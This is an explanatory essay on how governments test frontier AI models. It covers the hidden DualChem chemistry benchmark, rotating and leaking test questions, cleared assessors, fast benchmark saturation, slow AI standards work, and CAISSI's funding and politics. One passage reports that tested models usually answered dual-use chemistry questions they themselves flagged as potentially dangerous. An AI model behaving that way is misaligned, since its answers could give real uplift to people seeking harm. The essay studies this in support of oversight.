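DualChem, which the testing company Scale AI released in October 2026, uses hidden questions in a field where publication could do harm. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, and the government chose chemistry as its subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process could make a useful material or a dangerous one.

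Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

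This design would be useful to a regulator that needs a score it can trust on a subject it can't discuss openly. With 600 questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between the typical model and the best. But outsiders can't check the answer key, and faulty questions may account for some of the missing 33%. Scale also hopes to learn how much a model helps a novice, which can't be measured from the model's answers alone. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggested the same for biology.

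Test questions can leak even if they are never put on the web. A tester who sends a question to a model on the developer's servers exposes it to the developer, unless the two have agreed that nobody will store or read it. This problem is more serious for the NSA, which must either run the model on its own machines or send classified tasks to a company. Scale AI works for private clients as well as governments, so a regulator would also want to know whether the people who wrote the questions later work for the developers.

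### Rotating the questions

Test questions eventually stop being useful, even if they never leak. In a study for RAND, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. A tester therefore has to keep writing harder questions whether or not it keeps them secret, and could publish the old ones as it retires them.

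A regulator could draw 200 questions from a hidden pool, use them for three months and then publish them with their answers. Companies would see what kind of question to expect, and outside experts could find errors in the answer key, though a few months late. A company appealing a result would soon be able to challenge the actual questions. This design would make the regulator's decisions easier to defend in court than the other designs would, as long as the subject is safe to publish. For chemistry or biology, the regulator might have to show the retired questions only to vetted experts.

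The difficulty has to stay constant, or the threshold will in effect change without anyone deciding to change it. On the log-odds scale that Keller and colleagues use for ability and difficulty, a model that answers 73% of one set correctly would answer only 62% of a set that was half a unit harder. Under a threshold of 70%, the same model would count as dangerous in one quarter and harmless in the next. Test designers deal with this by using some of the same questions in both sets. If models do about as well as before on the repeated questions but worse on the new ones, the new ones are harder, and the tester can adjust the scores. But the repeated questions stay in use longer, so they are the most likely to leak.

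Rotation also uses up expert questions quickly. At 200 questions a quarter, a set the size of DualChem would last nine months. China requires AI providers to update their test questions every month but lets them write the questions themselves. This saves the state money but loses most of the protection that secrecy provides.

### Cleared outside assessors

Some test content will stay classified permanently, so only outsiders with security clearances will be able to check it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors under Executive Order 14409. Its candidates include centres run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend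 on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

Assessors of this kind could repeat a test and find errors in it without revealing anything. None of the accountability measures Hickok mentions would guarantee this. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord can't fill the role because, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they check the companies' own controls, not the government's benchmark.

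The proposed centres are more independent of the developers than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, so a centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. A regulator could reduce that pressure by letting a body outside the department choose the assessor, or by requiring the assessor to report its disagreements to Congress.

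Adding another assessor also means more work within a window of at most 30 days. The Federation accepts that its proposal would take time and money but thinks the burden is manageable. Assessors could do much of the checking before any model arrives, since they don't need the latest model to find an impossible task, a scoring script that misreads answers or a misplaced router.

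## Whether standards can be revised as fast as AI changes

A test that an assessor has checked carefully can still be too easy for a model that arrives months later. A standard that contains tests stays useful only if people can update it faster than models outgrow those tests. Recent tests of frontier models have stayed useful for between a few months and about two years, while an international standard normally takes about three years to write.

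### How long tests last

AI models went from solving few of FrontierMath's hardest problems, Tier 4, to solving nearly all of them in about 14 months. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the benchmark and cut the tier to 43 problems, but faulty answers could explain only a small part of the rise.

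ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the launch. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different setup that used OpenAI's features for managing a model's context. Depending on the setup, the test therefore had either more than a third of its scale left for measuring further progress or almost none.

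METR has run out of tasks that are long enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A month later, its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were so far apart that it trusted none of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers checked it. None of these three tests measures a danger directly, but AISI's hacking tests, including Zero Energy, have become outdated in much the same way.

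A saturated test can still be somewhat useful to a regulator. If taking over a network like Zero Energy is dangerous, it remains dangerous when every new model can do it. But the test then leads to the same requirements for every frontier model, so the regulator needs a harder test to decide which models need additional ones.

### How long standards take

An old ISO planning chart allows up to three years for a normal project and two for an accelerated one. According to another ISO chart, this period begins when members approve the project, so it excludes the time spent proposing it. At the later votes, two-thirds of the participating national bodies must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.

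ISO and IEC are developing TS 42119-8, a specification for testing generative AI that covers red-teaming and how to interpret results. It was at ISO's proposal stage in June 2025. Singapore promoted it in April 2026 at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a newly registered project, though a working group had prepared a draft. By comparison, the AI math benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 was released in July 2025 and saturated in September 2026.

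The European Union's record is worse. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August. In a newsletter post, Smith attributes the delay to the scope of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

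CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, the organisations would publish it without a formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. The approach is reasonable if the next version comes quickly. But companies that follow one of these standards get legal protection, so a text with an already reported fault could protect them for years.

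The first of the standards took effect on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. It covers an organisation's quality management, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission checks each standard against the AI Act before giving it legal effect. That check took up the three months after adoption, and any later edition would also have to go through it.

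The EU also postponed the duties the standards were meant to support, partly because the standards were late. The duties for uses the Act lists as high-risk moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. When a government makes a legal duty depend on an unfinished standard, a delay to the standard can therefore delay the duty too.

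By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, which include all the frontier models. It refers companies to the Code of Practice, but European Parliament Research notes that only an official standard gives them a presumption of compliance. If the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the work took another 41 months, the first standard would arrive in June 2030.

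### Nine doublings

If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, then over a project that lasts *T* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

Estimates of *d* vary. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. AISI and Anthropic have since estimated about four months. At that rate a three-year project spans nine doublings, a factor of 512:

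| Length of project | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 | about 300 |
| 3 years | 35 | 512 | about 5,000 |

There are good reasons not to take the larger numbers literally. After nine doublings, a model that handles 16-hour tasks today would handle tasks that take a person about four working years. Nobody has timed people on such tasks, so nobody could confirm the result. Developers also need more computing power and money to keep up the pace, and they sometimes pause, as OpenAI did with its largest training run in August. And a 512-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 512 times as dangerous. But progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training often draw very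 different conclusions about timelines from the same data, and advise governments to prepare for a range of futures.

For a fixed set of tasks, though, it hardly matters which column is right. Even at the slowest rate, the length of the tasks models can manage grows by a factor of 35 in three years, and few tests include tasks that much longer than the best model can manage. Suppose a test's hardest tasks are 16 times as long as the best model can manage. With a doubling time of four months, the test would last 16 months. To last through a three-year project and then the five years before ISO's usual review, its hardest tasks would have to be about 17 million times as long, so a committee can't solve this problem by writing harder tasks.

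### Which parts go out of date

Procedures last longer because most of them don't depend on how capable the model is. The formula for the variance of a score is the same for a model that scores 5% and one that scores 95%. In ten years, testers will still need to record the model version and the number of attempts. ISO's (2025) specification for testing AI systems builds on an existing series of standards for testing ordinary software, adding detail where AI differs.

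But a procedure can also become outdated when people start testing a different kind of system. Advice written for single questions, such as the International Network's guide, leaves out much of what matters when testing an agent. Specific numbers in a procedure also become outdated quickly. If a rule fixed the computing budget at 2.5 million tokens, tests would already understate what the best models can do, but a requirement to disclose the budget could last for decades.

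### Faster ways to revise

Drafters can use this difference by splitting the standard in two. The main text would name the capability, require testing and specify who decides. A dated technical annex would contain the tasks, the computing budget and the threshold, and the law would refer to whichever annex is in force. A regulator could then replace an outdated test without a legislative vote.

The developer still needs to know which annex will apply. Using the one in force when training starts gives the developer full notice, but the test may be a doubling or two behind by the time the model is ready. Using the one in force when the model is submitted keeps the test current, but the developer may have planned for a different threshold. A sensible compromise would be for the regulator to announce changes to the capability or the threshold perhaps six months ahead, but swap in new tasks of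 the same difficulty at any time, since developers shouldn't see those in advance anyway.

If two rival companies submit models a week apart and the tests change in between, their models would face different tests. The regulator can fix this fairly easily by running both models on both versions, at least for automated tests. That would be much harder with a human uplift study that takes months.

An agency can also put the technical detail in guidance that it amends on its own authority. This ought to be the fastest method, but NIST's January draft on benchmark evaluations still appears unfinished. Guidance can also change too easily, since an agency that can rewrite a threshold in a week could do so after seeing a particular company's score. To protect equal treatment, the law would have to require the agency to publish its reasons and give a minimum period of notice except in emergencies,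 and bar it from applying a new threshold to results it already has.

In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) propose that a standing group of vetted independent researchers within the bodies created by the AI Act should revise the standards. They argue that standards for such a young field could do harm if nobody adapts them. They also want tests to be portable, meaning that different organisations can run them on their own equipment without rewriting them. This makes revision easier, because laboratories don't all have to rebuild their software when a regulator changes a test.

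A standing group would be quicker than a large committee and less exposed to political pressure than a single agency. It could still treat companies unequally if its members worked with some of them, and few people with the necessary expertise lack such ties.

Most standards bodies already schedule reviews, but at long intervals. ISO reviews its international standards every five years and its technical specifications every three, according to Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle*. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if the largest changes come in the late 2020s. They suggest defining events that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. A testing standard could have similar triggers. For example, it could require the regulator to review a test within 60 days if any model scored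 above 80% or an audit found faults in more than 5% of the tasks. Developers would know the triggers in advance, so they would have more notice than a surprise review gives them.

An expiry date ends a test's legal force after a fixed period unless someone renews it, so an outdated test can't stay in force through neglect. But if officials miss the date, there may be no test at all, and a company could time a release to fall in the gap. Officials under pressure might also renew the test without examining it. It would be safer if only the benefit of passing expired. After 12 months, say, a clean result on the old test would no longer count in the developer's favour, but a dangerous result would still trigger the same duties.

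### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's zero drafts are meant to speed up the work of international standards committees. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, uses the comments to write a full draft and then submits it to a standards body. The committee can change the text, so developers can't assume the final standard will match the zero draft, but they can see well in advance what it may require. Smaller companies and outside researchers can also comment without joining a committee.

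NIST's zero drafts project began in March 2025. Sixteen months later, NIST published its first full draft, on how to document models and datasets for the public. Its draft on testing was still an outline in July 2026. ISO's accelerated track might save a year by going straight to a committee draft, which a good zero draft could supply. But if NIST takes 16 months to prepare the zero draft, the whole process could take longer than before. In his slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, project leader Jesse Dunietz presents it as still an open question whether the process will be faster.

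Zero drafts look more useful for improving procedures than for keeping tests current. No committee, however well prepared, will replace a set of test tasks every few months, so some public body will have to do that and will need staff for it.

### What it takes to keep tests current

Suppose an institute maintains ten sets of tests, each of which stays useful for 14 months and takes one team five months to replace. The institute needs about 3.6 teams (10 × 5 / 14) building new tests at all times. If the tests stay useful for only six months, it needs about 8.3.

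CAISSI would struggle to support that many. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for 33 people. Eight teams of four would take 32 of them, leaving one person to test new models, write guidance and work with the standards bodies, and no money for computing.

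Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a slightly higher figure of about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. It puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Despite their different ratios, both reports imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

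CAISI's basic budget has stayed the same for three years while AI models have changed a great deal. A House bill would raise it to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will need about $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that people with the skills to test models can easily earn more in the private sector.

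Besides its money problems, CAISI has had frequent changes of leadership. In April 2026, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman took over as acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman also runs NIST. A team without a permanent director can keep writing tests, but will find it harder to defend an unpopular threshold.

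In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST has kept issuing guidance, so CAISI's work still reaches the public in some form. But without the assessments, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's tests have saturated or how it uses them.

### Closer to the White House

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press later reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the industry.

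The old arrangement also had drawbacks. Transformer describes CAISSI as only peripherally involved when the government restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6 in the summer, even though the centre seems to have tested at least one of the Anthropic models days before the government acted. No company or federal agency has to listen to it. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

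They have a point, because AISI is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer finds that it has more influence. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISSI, though CAISSI may have reported its findings privately.

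AISI also publishes its methods, results and mistakes, so outsiders would have some chance of noticing if a minister had pressured it. CAISSI has moved closer to political decisions while publishing less. It is therefore poorly placed to revise standards quickly, because a regulator that can change a test at short notice needs some way to show that it isn't targeting a particular company.

Informal arrangements also depend on who holds office. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Cairncross was leaving his post less than six weeks after the report that CAISSI staff would answer to him. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became acting cyber director. The House bill would write CAISSI's responsibilities into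 law, which wouldn't prevent political pressure but would make it harder to reassign the centre's work unnoticed.

### Whether a test institute has to do research

Some people want a government institute to run only tests that others have developed. This would be cheaper, and there are plenty of suppliers. METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and RAND all build or study tests, and CAISSI has already relied on Scale AI for DualChem. Researchers also tend to prefer inventing new methods to repeating old ones, while a regulator often needs the same test repeated many times in the same way. And an institute that judges companies with its own tests has a reason to defend those tests when someone finds a fault.

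Somebody at the institute has to notice when a test has stopped working. That means reading transcripts, checking answer keys and trying better prompts and tools, and people who can do this well could usually build a test themselves. An institute without them would have to rely on the supplier to say whether the test still works. Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit that access or drop the evaluators. A government institute is in a somewhat stronger position, even under voluntary agreements.

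Doing research probably also helps with recruitment. Kratsios wants specialists to come to government for "tours of duty", but a public institute that can't match private salaries has to offer them something else, because few good researchers would take a pay cut to run tests that other people wrote.

So an institute needs enough research staff to find faults in any test it uses and to replace the most important tests itself, but it can buy the others. It should also keep the people who build a test separate from those who decide what a company's result means, as far as a small staff allows.

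Standards bodies need this research too, and they can use only published work. For its zero drafts, NIST picks topics that already have a "science-backed body of work". As long as CAISSI's assessments stay private, the committees will have to learn how well tests still work on new models mainly from AISI, independent researchers and the companies whose models the standards are supposed to cover.
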